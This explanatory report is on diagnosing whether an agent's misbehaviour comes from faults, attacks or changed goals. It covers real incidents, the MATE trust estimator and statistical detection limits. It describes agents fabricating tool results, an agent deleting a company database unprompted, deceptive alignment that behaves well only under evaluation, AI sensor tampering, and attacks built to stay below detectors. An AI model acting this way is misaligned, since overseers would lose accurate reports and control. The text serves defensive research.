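Agents may report readings that they never received. In Gurram's tests on 13 models, agents reported a tool's result when no tool had run in between 0% of runs (GPT-4o) and 42.5% (one version of Llama 3.1). This was largely because the test software accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run before making the call. The model had filled in the result it predicted. Rates might be much lower with other software, but the observer should still take readings from the tool's log, since the agent's summary may not come from a tool.

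The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent blames a sign, a privacy rule or a missing record, the observer can check the image, the standing instructions or the database. The explanation counts as evidence to the extent that this check confirms it.

### Damage without an attacker

Some destructive actions appear to involve neither a false reading nor an outsider. According to Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, an agent deleted the entire database of the company PocketOS while trying to fix a login credential mismatch during a routine task. Zenity Labs is part of a security vendor and gives the story second-hand, so the details need confirmation from PocketOS.

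The same article says that no attacker was involved, but that nobody can be sure what triggered the deletion without the full record of the run. Its hypothesis is that agents try hard to complete their tasks and work around whatever blocks them. If so, the credentials error was accurate, and the agent decided to delete because it was pursuing its goal.

AttriGuard and MELON would probably have raised no alarm. An error message about credentials contains no instruction for AttriGuard to remove, so the deletion would likely reappear in its replay. The deletion would be unlikely to appear in MELON's masked run, where the agent has no task for the error to block. An observer who took the lack of an alarm to mean that all was well would have let the deletion go ahead.

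Zenity Labs also tried to predict harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, which would avoid relying on what the model says. The researchers began harmful answers to 500 medical, legal and security questions, let the model continue, and trained a classifier to predict whether the model would carry on or correct itself. Always guessing that the model would correct itself was right about 76% of the time, and the best classifier did only about 5 percentage points better. When the researchers trained the classifier on one subject and tested it on another, its predictions were of no use in five of the six combinations.

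In a case like the deletion, the observer therefore needs to see the standing instructions, the user's request, and every tool call and result. If the results contain no planted instructions and match an independent record, injection and a false reading both become much less likely.

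## When behaviour cannot settle the cause

Some causes can't be told apart however much data the observer collects, because every possible record is as likely under one cause as under the other. This is true of the worn sensor and the careful intruder who gets past the weighted-average test, if the observer sees only the road and the robot's actions. A cleverer statistic can't help, because it is calculated from the same record.

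### Nearly identical evidence

Two causes may also give almost the same probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here x runs over the possible records, and P(x) and Q(x) are their probabilities under the two causes. The distance is 0 if the causes are indistinguishable and 1 if no record could come from both.

If a faulty sensor and outside compromise are equally likely beforehand, choosing the cause that makes the observed record more probable gives the lowest possible error rate. That rate is ½ Σ_x min(P(x), Q(x)), which equals (1 − TV)/2, where P and Q are the probability distributions of records under the two causes and TV is the total variation distance between them.

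The distance depends on what the observer records. In a district where half of all crossings are blocked, the robot whose technician connected the sensor the wrong way round logs "blocked" half the time, just as a healthy robot does, and its actions fit those readings. For an observer with only the log, the distance between the two robots is 0 and the error is 50%. With a camera above the crossing, the distance at a single blocked crossing is 0.864, and the error falls to 6.8%.

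Small distances grow slowly as records accumulate. Suppose a worn sensor would make the robot go at 49% of blocked crossings, while a particular intruder would make it go at 52%. If the observer counts only how often it goes, the figures are roughly:

| Blocked crossings | Total variation distance | Smallest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 48.5% |
| 100 | 0.24 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 17% |
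| 2,500 | 0.87 | 7% |
| 6,000 | 0.98 | 1% |

Wald's sequential test needs fewer crossings on average than a fixed-size test because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Each crossing provides about 0.0018 nats of evidence on average, so reaching a 1% error rate takes an average of 0.98 × 4.6 / 0.0018, or about 2,500 crossings. If the two rates were only 0.003 apart, the average would be about 250,000.

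Even these figures assume that the observer knows exactly how worn the sensor is. A sensor that reads "clear" at 53% of blocked crossings, instead of 50%, would also make the robot go at 52% of them. If the observer can't rule out that extra wear, no number of crossings will show which explanation is right.

### Attacks that stay close to normal

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) build this limit into their definition of an attack. They study false readings sent to agents that learned their policies in simulation. An ε-illusory attack does as much harm as it can while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's normal record and its record under attack at or below ε. The record includes the agent's readings and actions. In a perfect illusory attack, the divergence is zero.

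The divergence limits every possible detector. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of attacks that the detector misses, then

α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of 3% and the divergence over the whole record is 0.01 nats, it can catch at most about 6% of attacks. At 0.1 nats, the limit is about 17%. At zero divergence, the detector raises the alarm equally often with and without an attack.

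Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this on four standard simulated control tasks, using a detector tuned to give false alarms in 3% of episodes. The table shows how often it raised the alarm:

| Task | Earlier type of attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| CartPole | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
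| Hopper | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

The hidden attacks still did a lot of damage. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the average score fell from 500 to 11 under the ε-illusory attack and to 30 under the perfect one. But staying hidden sometimes limits the damage an attacker can do. In Hopper, the perfect attack reduced the score only from 958 to 679, while the earlier type of attack reduced it to −762.

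Ten people also watched videos of the two simplest tasks and judged whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. They marked 34% of normal videos as different, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks and 81% of those with the earlier type of attack. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the first two rates.

The attacks are hidden from an observer who has only the agent's own record. In CartPole the pole actually falls, and someone with a separate view of it would know within seconds that something was wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the channels that carry readings, as well as building better detectors. Their attacker had a working model of the simulated world, which a real attacker might lack.

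The experiments compare attacks with normal operation, but the inequality holds for any two causes. An attacker may even find it easier to imitate a fault, since the readings don't have to look normal.

### Normal readings during sabotage

The best-known real case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses the code together with the plant's design. One version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protected the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. It infected industrial controllers, each able to manage valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges.

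According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, the Stuxnet malware recorded the system's normal values and replayed them during an attack so that the operators wouldn't know anything was wrong. The controller's legitimate program also received pre-recorded input, which Symantec confirmed, according to the Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011). A log of that input would therefore have looked normal too. In this report's terms, Stuxnet combined a sensor attack on the legitimate program with a takeover of the commands.

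Broken centrifuges might have given the sabotage away, but they were already common at Natanz. Langner describes the centrifuges as an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. The plant coped by isolating any centrifuge that began to vibrate and replacing it while the rest kept running. Isolated centrifuges appeared as grey dots on the operators' screens, and these are visible even in official press photographs from 2008.

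Sabotage is harder to detect where machines often fail anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant normally loses ten machines a week and sabotage destroys one more each week. If the losses are independent, each week supplies about 0.048 nats of evidence, and Wald's test needs about 93 weeks on average to detect the change with a 1% error rate. If the plant normally lost one machine every ten weeks, the test would detect the same sabotage in about three weeks.

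Investigators eventually identified the attack from its code. Somebody had submitted a sample to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in 2007, but Langner says no antivirus company understood it at the time. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) makes the plausible but untestable claim that nobody would have discovered this version without the later, cruder one that attracted public attention.

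Even the code shows only what the attackers meant to do. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and that the problems international inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could, in theory, have had a completely different cause.

### Separating goals from mistakes

An agent's behaviour depends on what it is trying to do and on how well it does it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They write the agent's policy as

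π = p(R)

where R is a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each state, and p is a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its errors.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore the reward function and always produce the policy in question. Suppose a robot sometimes drives into obstacles. All of these accounts predict its behaviour equally well:

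| Goal | Planner | What a collision means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver parcels safely | Competent, with some errors | A mistake |
| Do exactly what the robot does | Perfect | A success |
| Avoid doing what the robot does | Always chooses the worst action | A complete failure |
| None | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's action in every situation.

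Preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the last three, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. Any account that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into one of the contrived accounts, so those accounts are close to the simplest available. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little code, so simplicity can't even determine whether the agent wants something or its opposite.

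They also argue that the sensible account is usually longer, since it has to specify all the agent's particular errors. This part is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about human biases instead of a proof. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible account was the shortest.

The result matters for diagnosing takeovers. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who behaves normally in some situations and follows an outsider's wishes in others. The outsider may have overridden the person's goals, or the person may always have had goals that called for this behaviour in those situations. Both explanations predict exactly the same actions. Similarly, if a delivery robot starts taking parcels to a strange warehouse, an observer can't tell from its actions whether an intruder sent it there or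 its policy was always to go there under that day's conditions.

To get an answer, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals or about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Earlier researchers have used several:

- Noisy rationality assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so the agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. It fails when errors are systematic. The robot with the inverted sensor goes at 92.2% of blocked crossings and waits at 6.8%. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that it values hitting obstacles, by a margin of ln(0.922 / 0.068) = 2.6 units.
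- A list of specific errors, such as short-sighted planning, lets the observer estimate goals and errors together. The blind spots in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' model are an assumption of this kind. An error that isn't on the list will distort the inferred goals.
- Examples with known goals let the observer learn how the agent plans and apply that knowledge elsewhere. This works only if the agent plans in the same way in both settings.

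The delivery robot's designer can give the observer the healthy policy, which most of the earlier tests rely on. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a bigger problem for an agent that has learned its own policy, when nobody can say in advance what it should do after each reading.

### When the observer's camera is wrong

The comparison between a robot and the road also assumes that the observer sees the road correctly. Suppose 20% of crossings are blocked, and the camera above each crossing recognises every blocked one but also labels a quarter of the clear ones as blocked. Half of the crossings with a "blocked" label are then really clear. At these labelled crossings, a healthy robot goes with probability

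0.5 × 0.058 + 0.5 × 0.922 = 0.49

A robot with the worn sensor goes exactly this often when the camera is accurate. At crossings labelled clear, both robots go 92.2% of the time. The robot's log doesn't help tell the explanations apart either, because in both cases half of its readings at crossings labelled blocked are "clear".

The one remaining difference is that the faulty camera labels 40% of crossings as blocked instead of 20%, which an observer with reliable traffic records would notice. Without them, someone has to check the camera directly. If a person visits ten clear crossings, the chance that this camera labels all ten correctly is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

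An attacker may also have compromised the camera. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, considers the more extreme case in which an AI system itself corrupts the measurements people use to judge it, making the result look good.

### When the agent's goals have changed

An agent can also pursue a wrong goal that it learned in training, even though nothing has broken and nobody has interfered. The observer can't rule this out by checking the log of readings, as they could with the careful intruder. A robot that has learned to value speed over safety may also drive on after a "blocked" reading, and the observer could mistake this for a takeover.

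Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes a way to describe such agents, using two imaginary AI gardeners, Alpha and Beta, whose owners want natural gardens with native plants. Alpha has formed a different idea of beauty and openly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers grass, which takes less effort to maintain. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and replaces them afterwards. Young calls Alpha's problem goal drift and Beta's deceptive alignment.

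The framework uses four variables: the human's intended goal H, the agent's actual goal A, its behaviour B, and O, which is 1 when someone is evaluating the agent and 0 otherwise. It compares them through mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The main conditions are:

| Condition | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Goal drift | I(H; A) is far below the entropy of H, the total uncertainty about the human's goal |
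| Drift without deception | I(A; B given O = 1) ≈ I(A; B given O = 0) |
| Deceptive alignment | I(A; B given O = 1) is far below I(A; B given O = 0) |

Alpha's behaviour reveals its goal whether or not anyone is watching, while Beta's does so mainly when nobody is watching. Young accepts that the two may look the same during evaluation.

The formulas have problems even as definitions. Mutual information measures whether two things vary together, not whether they agree. Suppose half of all owners want flowers and half want grass, and the agent always adopts the opposite goal. The owner's goal then determines the agent's, so I(H; A) is at its maximum, and this would not count as drift under the framework. The opposite problem arises with a single agent that has one fixed goal. There is no uncertainty about A to reduce, so A's mutual information with anything is zero, and the formula for deception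 can never hold.

The observer would also need to know the agent's actual goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the observer can't infer it from behaviour without further assumptions. Young admits that these quantities are still very hard to measure in a language model.

The paper proposes an experiment but reports no results from one. In it, a simple agent would collect one type of item during evaluation and get a higher reward for another type during deployment. The observer would infer the agent's actual goal from what the agent learned to prefer in deployment. This builds the conclusion into the method by assuming that the agent shows its real goal when nobody is evaluating it. The human's goal and the inferred goal also stay fixed in the experiment as described, so every mutual information term in the predicted pattern would be zero. The later claim that the experiment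 "demonstrates" the framework's signatures overstates what is only a proposal.

One of Young's suggestions, useful even without the formulas, is to vary whether the agent seems to be under evaluation and check whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a robot proceeds at 6 of 100 blocked crossings with an inspector present and at 49 of 100 without one. A worn sensor's errors wouldn't normally depend on inspectors, although they might seem to if inspectors came only on dull days and low sun caused the misreadings. The difference would point away from a simple fault, but not specifically towards a deceptive agent, because an intruder who interferes only when no inspector is present would produce the same figures.

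### Looking inside the agent

If two explanations fit an agent's behaviour equally well, the reasoning behind the behaviour might still distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want to win money, and stay in because her cards suggest she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and stay in because his confidence suggests she is behind. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could see how she estimated her chances, and whether she stayed in because they were good or poor, could tell which explanation was right.

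Reading an algorithm this way works only if its parts mean what they seem to mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a neural network's variables don't have names.

ARC asks whether two mechanisms can always be told apart, even in principle. It considers an AI system that predicts what the sensors will show after each possible action, then chooses an action whose predicted readings look good. Those readings may look good because the action helps people, or because it tampers with the sensors. ARC hopes that the two mechanisms leave different traces inside the predictor, so that people could recognise tampering before the system acts.

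A test for prime numbers shows how this might fail. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail. For example, when n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. It is one of the rare Carmichael numbers, which have no repeated prime factors and for which n − 1 is a multiple of p − 1 for every prime factor p. Here, 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16.

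In the analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to good sensor readings, a prime to a good outcome, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Someone who knew only the Fermat test could check every step of the calculation and still not know whether the number that passed was a prime or a Carmichael number. A system that searched for numbers that pass the test and also have some property rare among primes might keep finding Carmichael numbers.

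The Rabin–Miller test is better because it also checks smaller powers on the way to the result. For 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰, whose square is 2²⁸⁰, leaves 67. If 561 were prime, any number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 would itself leave 1 or 560, so the 67 proves that 561 is not prime. ARC is concerned that a learning system might find the equivalent of the Fermat test without anyone finding the equivalent of Rabin–Miller. Mathematicians had no such method until the 1970s.

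The post gives no example of two clearly different mechanisms known to be impossible to tell apart efficiently. It still gives only about a 20% chance that there is a general rule that such mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, and that the rule is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This is an informal guess about a claim that nobody has yet stated precisely. ARC argues that if the rule fails for sensor tampering, understanding the system's internals won't help, because investigators would have no efficient procedure to apply. One fallback is to install many independent sensors and make them so hard to corrupt that doing the task honestly is easier.

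ARC is looking for a guarantee that covers the worst case, but many real investigations should be easier. For example, an observer can learn something useful by finding that the robot's software differs from the approved version, without solving the general problem.

Inspecting the agent's internals, however, can't help an observer tell an accidental sensor fault from an attack that imitates it. When the policy is intact, the agent's internal activity follows from the readings it receives. If the fault and the attack produce the same readings with the same probabilities, they also produce the same internal activity, and the observer has to look for the difference outside the agent, for instance by examining the sensor.

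## Repairing, isolating or trusting an agent when the cause is uncertain

Examining a sensor may take days, and someone has to decide before then whether the robot goes back on the road. That decision depends on how likely an attack is and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Weighing costs as well as probabilities

Suppose accidental faults are 99 times as common as attacks, and the evidence is 20 times as likely under an attack as under a fault. The odds of an attack are then 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. A fault is still about five times as likely, so an observer who went by probability alone would repair the robot and return it to service.

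Let the cost of needlessly isolating a faulty robot be 1 unit, and suppose that returning a compromised one to service costs 50. If p is the probability of an attack and correct decisions cost nothing extra, the average costs are

repair and return: 50 × p

isolate: 1 × (1 − p)

When the probability of compromise is 17%, the expected loss is 8.4 units from repair and 0.83 from isolation, so isolation is the better choice. The two losses are equal when the probability is 1/51, or about 2%.

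More generally, if wrongly returning a robot does R times as much harm as wrongly isolating one, isolation is right when p is above 1 / (1 + R). The third column shows how strongly the evidence must favour an attack for p to reach that threshold when faults are 99 times as common as attacks.

| R | Isolate above | Evidence needed | Best choice at 17% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2% | 2 to 1 | Isolate |
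| 10 | 9% | 10 to 1 | Isolate |
| 5 | 16.7% | 20 to 1 | Isolate, by a hair |
| 2 | 33% | 50 to 1 | Repair |
| 1 | 50% | 99 to 1 | Repair |

Repair is the better choice when the robot can do little harm or when people badly need it. Withdrawing a robot that delivers insulin to patients who have no other supply would endanger them, which lowers R.

The prior odds are usually a rough guess, but the decision may not depend much on them. With R at 50 and the same evidence, isolation remains the better choice until faults are about 1,000 times as common as attacks.

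The observer can also keep the robot off the road and run another test, but this is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a new test, independent of the earlier evidence, gives the right answer 90% of the time for faults and attacks alike. If it indicates a fault, the probability of an attack falls from 17% to 2.2%, which is still above the 2% limit, so the observer would isolate the robot whatever the result. If the test is 95% accurate and indicates a fault, the probability falls to 1.1% and repair becomes the better choice. The average loss from wrong decisions then drops from 0.83 to 0.46 units, so this test is worth running if the loss from running it is less than 0.37 units.

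### Competence and integrity

People may distrust a robot because they doubt its competence (how well it senses and acts) or its integrity (whether an outsider controls what it senses, decides or does). Mud on the lens makes a robot less competent without affecting its integrity. An intruder at the controls compromises the robot's integrity, even if it still senses and acts well.

Some methods consider only competence. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) rank vehicles by the quality of their view. In their example, four vehicles near a pedestrian each report whether they have detected anyone. The vehicle that is closest and has the best viewing angle ranks first. Two of the others can't be ranked against each other, because one is closer and the other has a better angle.

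Under one of the rules, every vehicle adopts the belief of the top-ranked vehicle. This is sensible if all errors are accidental, since the vehicle with the best view is least likely to be wrong. But an intruder who takes over that vehicle can decide what the whole group believes.

### How the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator works

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) defines trust as a mixture of competence and integrity. Its Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) is for vehicles and roadside sensors that report the objects they detect to a central computer. The computer combines these reports into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position and motion.

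MATE keeps a trust score for every agent and every track. Each score is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of good and bad evidence. The average trust is α / (α + β). Each round has four steps:

1. The old scores fade. In one version, α and β drift back towards their starting values, so agents that nobody has checked recently don't keep a firm reputation.
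2. Each agent estimates which area it can see and sends this estimate to the computer. It uses its own lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to find where buildings and vehicles block the view. The computer then works out which objects the agent should have reported.
3. It updates the trust in each track, using the current trust in the agents.
4. It updates the trust in each agent, using the new trust in the tracks.

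No sensor measures trust directly, so MATE builds what Hallyburton and Pajic call pseudomeasurements. Each has a value v and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1:

| Situation | Value for the track | Value for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reports the object | 1 | Trust in the track |
| Agent should see the object but doesn't report it | 0 | 1 − trust in the track |
| Object is outside the agent's view | None | None |

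The confidence for a track is the average trust in the agent. The confidence for an agent is 1 minus the variance of the track's score, so a track with an uncertain score counts for less. Each pseudomeasurement adds c × v to α and c × (1 − v) to β.

Suppose three robots can clearly see the same crossing. Each has α = 8 and β = 2, an average trust of 0.80. Robot A reports an obstacle, and robots B and C don't. The obstacle's new track starts with α = 1 and β = 1. A's report adds 0.8 to α, and B and C not reporting it adds 1.6 to β, so trust in the obstacle becomes 1.8 / 4.4 = 0.41. A then receives a value of 0.41, which lowers its trust to 0.77. B and C each receive 0.59, and their trust falls to 0.78.

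The difference between A and the others is small, but MATE can give extra weight to bad evidence, on the principle that agents should lose trust faster than they gain it. If values below 0.5 add five times as much to β, A's trust falls to 0.64 while B and C stay at 0.78.

The computer then flags tracks with low trust scores but keeps them, because they still provide evidence about the agents that reported them. It also reduces how far a distrusted agent's reports can shift the estimated position of an object.

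### Results, and what a single score hides

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in simulated street junctions with four agents each. They measured error with a score that combines mistakes in position and in the number of objects.

In the first case, an attacker added stationary false objects to one agent's detections. MATE removed 94% of the extra error this added to the shared picture. In the second, two of the four agents reported false objects that moved, and MATE reduced the error by 76% on average. In the third, an attacker hid two real objects from one agent. The shared picture barely changed because the other agents still detected them, but MATE soon rated that agent as untrustworthy.

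In the first case, the trust scores were rated 87% for agents and 92% for tracks. These figures measure how close the average trust was to 1 for trustworthy agents and tracks and to 0 for untrustworthy ones. They are not the share of compromised agents that MATE caught, although the paper describes its results as detecting compromised agents with "near 90% accuracy".

A further reason for caution is that the agent score measures competence, even though attacks caused the poor tracking in these simulations. Hallyburton and Pajic decided which agents deserved trust by checking how accurately each one tracked the objects in its view, though they mention that they could have used a list of the attacked agents instead. An agent with a badly broken lidar therefore belongs in the distrusted group, and MATE is scored as correct for putting it there.

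Three things are lost when one score covers both kinds of trust:

- The score doesn't indicate the remedy. Two robots may both have a trust of 0.2 because their readings are poor, while the probability of an attack is 17% for one and 0.1% for the other. With R at 50, the observer should isolate the first and repair the second.
- Good behaviour means different things in the two cases. In the example above, robot A would regain a trust of 0.80 after about 11 fully credited reports, which could take little more than a second at the ten readings per second used in the simulations. That is reasonable if its lens was briefly dirty. An intruder could also send 11 honest reports and then resume the attack.
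- A fault usually affects some functions and spares others. A robot with a broken camera can still report its battery level and obey a remote driver. If an intruder may control the robot, those reports and responses are in doubt too.

Scoring an agent's competence and integrity separately helps only if the observer has separate evidence for each. Disagreement with other agents is mainly evidence about competence, since faults and attacks can both cause it. Evidence about integrity has to come from sources such as command logs, software checks and tests that feed the policy known readings. Without such evidence, the integrity score should stay near its starting value.

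Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that MATE can also penalise a sound agent when a track is wrongly distrusted. In the example, the obstacle might be real and a low sun might have blinded B and C. The researchers also warn that coordinated attackers can confirm each other's false objects, and that the method is ineffective where few agents share a view.

### An agent that mistakes attacks for bad luck

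The agent itself may also misjudge the cause. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that assumes its sensors fail at random when an attacker is really jamming them.

They model this as a game. At each turn, the agent chooses an action and a set of sensors to query. The attacker knows the true state and chooses which sensors to jam. A working sensor reports whether the agent is in the area it covers, and a jammed one returns only a failure. The agent keeps a list of the states it could be in, and the aim is to find a plan that reaches its goal with probability 1.

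Planning for random failures already gives some protection. In one example, a plan that relies on a certain pair of sensors is safe if both work. If one fails, the agent can't tell two states apart, and the right move in one state leads to disaster in the other. An agent that plans for failures rejects this plan and queries a different pair.

The weakness is the assumption that failures eventually stop. If a sensor fails 90% of the time at random, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that every attempt fails approaches zero as the agent keeps trying. Retrying until the sensor works therefore succeeds with probability 1 when failures are random, but it never succeeds if an attacker jams the sensor every time.

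This happens in a second example with four states, where only one sensor can distinguish the first state from the second. The attacker jams that sensor on every turn, and the agent keeps repeating an action it believes will eventually succeed. The agent counts three combinations of true state and belief as certain wins for itself, but the attacker is certain to win from all three.

The "cost of unawareness" in the paper's title is this set of situations in which the agent is wrong about who will win. The paper gives no figure for how often they would happen in practice. The analysis also assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can follow the agent's beliefs as well as its position.

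The agent could protect itself by limiting how long it attributes failures to chance. If a sensor normally fails in 10% of queries, independently, the probability of three failures in a row is 1 in 1,000. Such a run is evidence against random failure, but it doesn't show whether the sensor is broken or jammed, because either would make it fail every time. In both cases, the agent should stop waiting and find another way to get the information.

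### Maroochy: an attack mistaken for faults

The computer system that controlled Maroochy's sewers was new, so some trouble was to be expected. According to Abrams and Weiss, the engineer in charge of water and sewage recalled that at first it was easier to blame installation errors. The contractor reinstalled the software and checked the system, but the pumping stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically.

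There was no log of the radio messages that controlled the pumps. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the contractor began recording them in early February. An investigator named Yager traced the corrupting messages to pumping station 14, went there, and found it working properly with no sign of tampering.

He then changed the station's identification number from 14 to 3. Genuine messages from the station would now carry the number 3, so any message from "station 14" had to come from another device. The false messages continued. On 16 March, Yager briefly blocked them, but then he temporarily lost access to the network, and the sender switched to the number 1. A broken transmitter might send nonsense under the wrong number, but it is very unlikely to switch to a new number just after someone has blocked the old one.

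Knowing the cause did not stop the attack. The attacker could still reach the stations by radio, and cutting the link would have left 142 pumping stations without central control. Staff tried to run pumps by hand, but on 26 March one station overflowed. The attacker's actions released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

On 23 April, someone using the number 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. That night, police stopped Vitek Boden, the contractor's former site supervisor, who was already under surveillance. In his car they found a radio tuned to the system's frequencies, a control computer set to number 4, and a laptop whose start and shutdown times matched the attacks in Yager's log. The renumbering had already shown that a second device was sending the messages, and the equipment in the car linked that device to Boden.

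Boden argued in court that a malfunction or staff error could have produced some of the messages, pointing to identical ones sent on the same day under the numbers 000, 099 and 004. Expert witnesses said that maintenance staff had generated those under 000 and 099 while trying to repair the damage. The repair work had therefore left traces that resembled the attack, and it took specialists to tell the two apart. The court convicted Boden in October 2001.

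The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and the contractor more than A$500,000. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the number of faults did not return to normal until October 2000, months after the arrest, because the problems had compounded. An observer who expected every fault to stop after the arrest might have doubted the diagnosis.

### Illinois: a hack that never happened

The opposite mistake occurred in 2011 at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District near Springfield, Illinois. After a water pump failed, a repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address, made with a contractor's username. On 10 November, a state intelligence centre claimed in a report entitled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion" that an intruder in Russia had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out.

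The claim soon reached the press. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings* linked the incident to the malware used against Iran, although the Department of Homeland Security said at the time that it had no credible, corroborated evidence of a threat.

The *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) gives the official findings of ICS-CERT, the US government team for security incidents in industrial control systems. ICS-CERT could not confirm an intrusion from the log file it received. It sent investigators to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. Together with the FBI, it found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or malicious traffic from Russia.

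The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, told the Associated Press (2011) that he was on holiday in Russia in June when the utility phoned and asked him to look at some data. He logged in from there and gave his advice without mentioning where he was. The pump failed five months later. Mimlitz said that one phone call to him would have settled the matter immediately.

The log was accurate, but it recorded only an address and a username. A thief with the password and the contractor on holiday would have left the same entry, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was close to 1. Mimlitz and the utility's staff could supply the fact that distinguished them. The long gap between the login and the failure should also have raised doubts that the login caused the failure.

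Ruling out a hack did not explain why the pump failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad* attributes the incident to equipment failure in its headline, but ICS-CERT was still analysing the cause when it published its findings. According to RFE/RL, a Senate subcommittee found that the state centre and an office of the Department of Homeland Security kept spreading the report of a hack after the FBI had established that it was baseless.

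### Responses that suit either cause

Besides repairing or isolating the robot, the observer can let it work with less authority, for example by limiting its speed, keeping it away from valuable cargo and requiring a person to approve each crossing. These limits reduce the harm from either a bad sensor or an intruder.

Suppose restricted work costs 0.3 units if the robot is merely faulty, because deliveries are slower, and 5 units if it is compromised, because the limits prevent nine-tenths of the harm. With the other costs as before, the averages are:

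| Probability of attack | Repair and return | Restrict | Isolate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 17% | 8.40 | 1.09 | 0.83 |

Restriction is best between about 0.7% and 12%. That range includes many cases that would have led to isolation if repair and isolation were the only options. The advantage depends on the intruder being unable to remove the limits, so they should be enforced outside the robot's own software. The people who take over the robot's decisions also need enough time and staff, which Maroochy did not have.

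An independent sensor helps whether the cause is a fault or an attack, because it supplies the missing information without requiring a diagnosis. In the second example from Kulkarni and colleagues, the attacker can jam only one sensor at a time. If another sensor also covered the second state and the agent queried both, the attacker could no longer keep the agent from knowing which of the two states it was in. The new sensor adds equipment, maintenance and another source of false alarms, and it is wasted if it shares a weakness with the old one, as peers with the same software do.

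Preserving the logs should come before any repair, since reinstalling software or replacing parts can destroy evidence. Copying them may keep the robot out of service for a while, and storing them can expose customers' private information. An intruder may have altered the robot's own logs, so a copy kept on a separate machine is more trustworthy. Logs can also lead to a false alarm, as they did in the Illinois case, where a record of who was supposed to log in, and from where, would have made the login that caused it much easier to interpret.

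When the cause is uncertain, operators can replace the sensor and reload the approved software at the same time, but this works against an intruder only if they also close the route the intruder used, for instance by changing passwords and keys. At Maroochy, reinstalling the software achieved little because the intruder got in by radio.

An attacker can also exploit a low threshold for isolation. When R is 50, evidence that favours an attack by 2 to 1 is enough to take a robot off the road, and such evidence may be easy to create. Someone who shines a light into the camera at the right moments could have a sound robot withdrawn day after day. Each needless isolation does only 1 unit of harm, but 50 of them do as much harm as returning one compromised robot to service.

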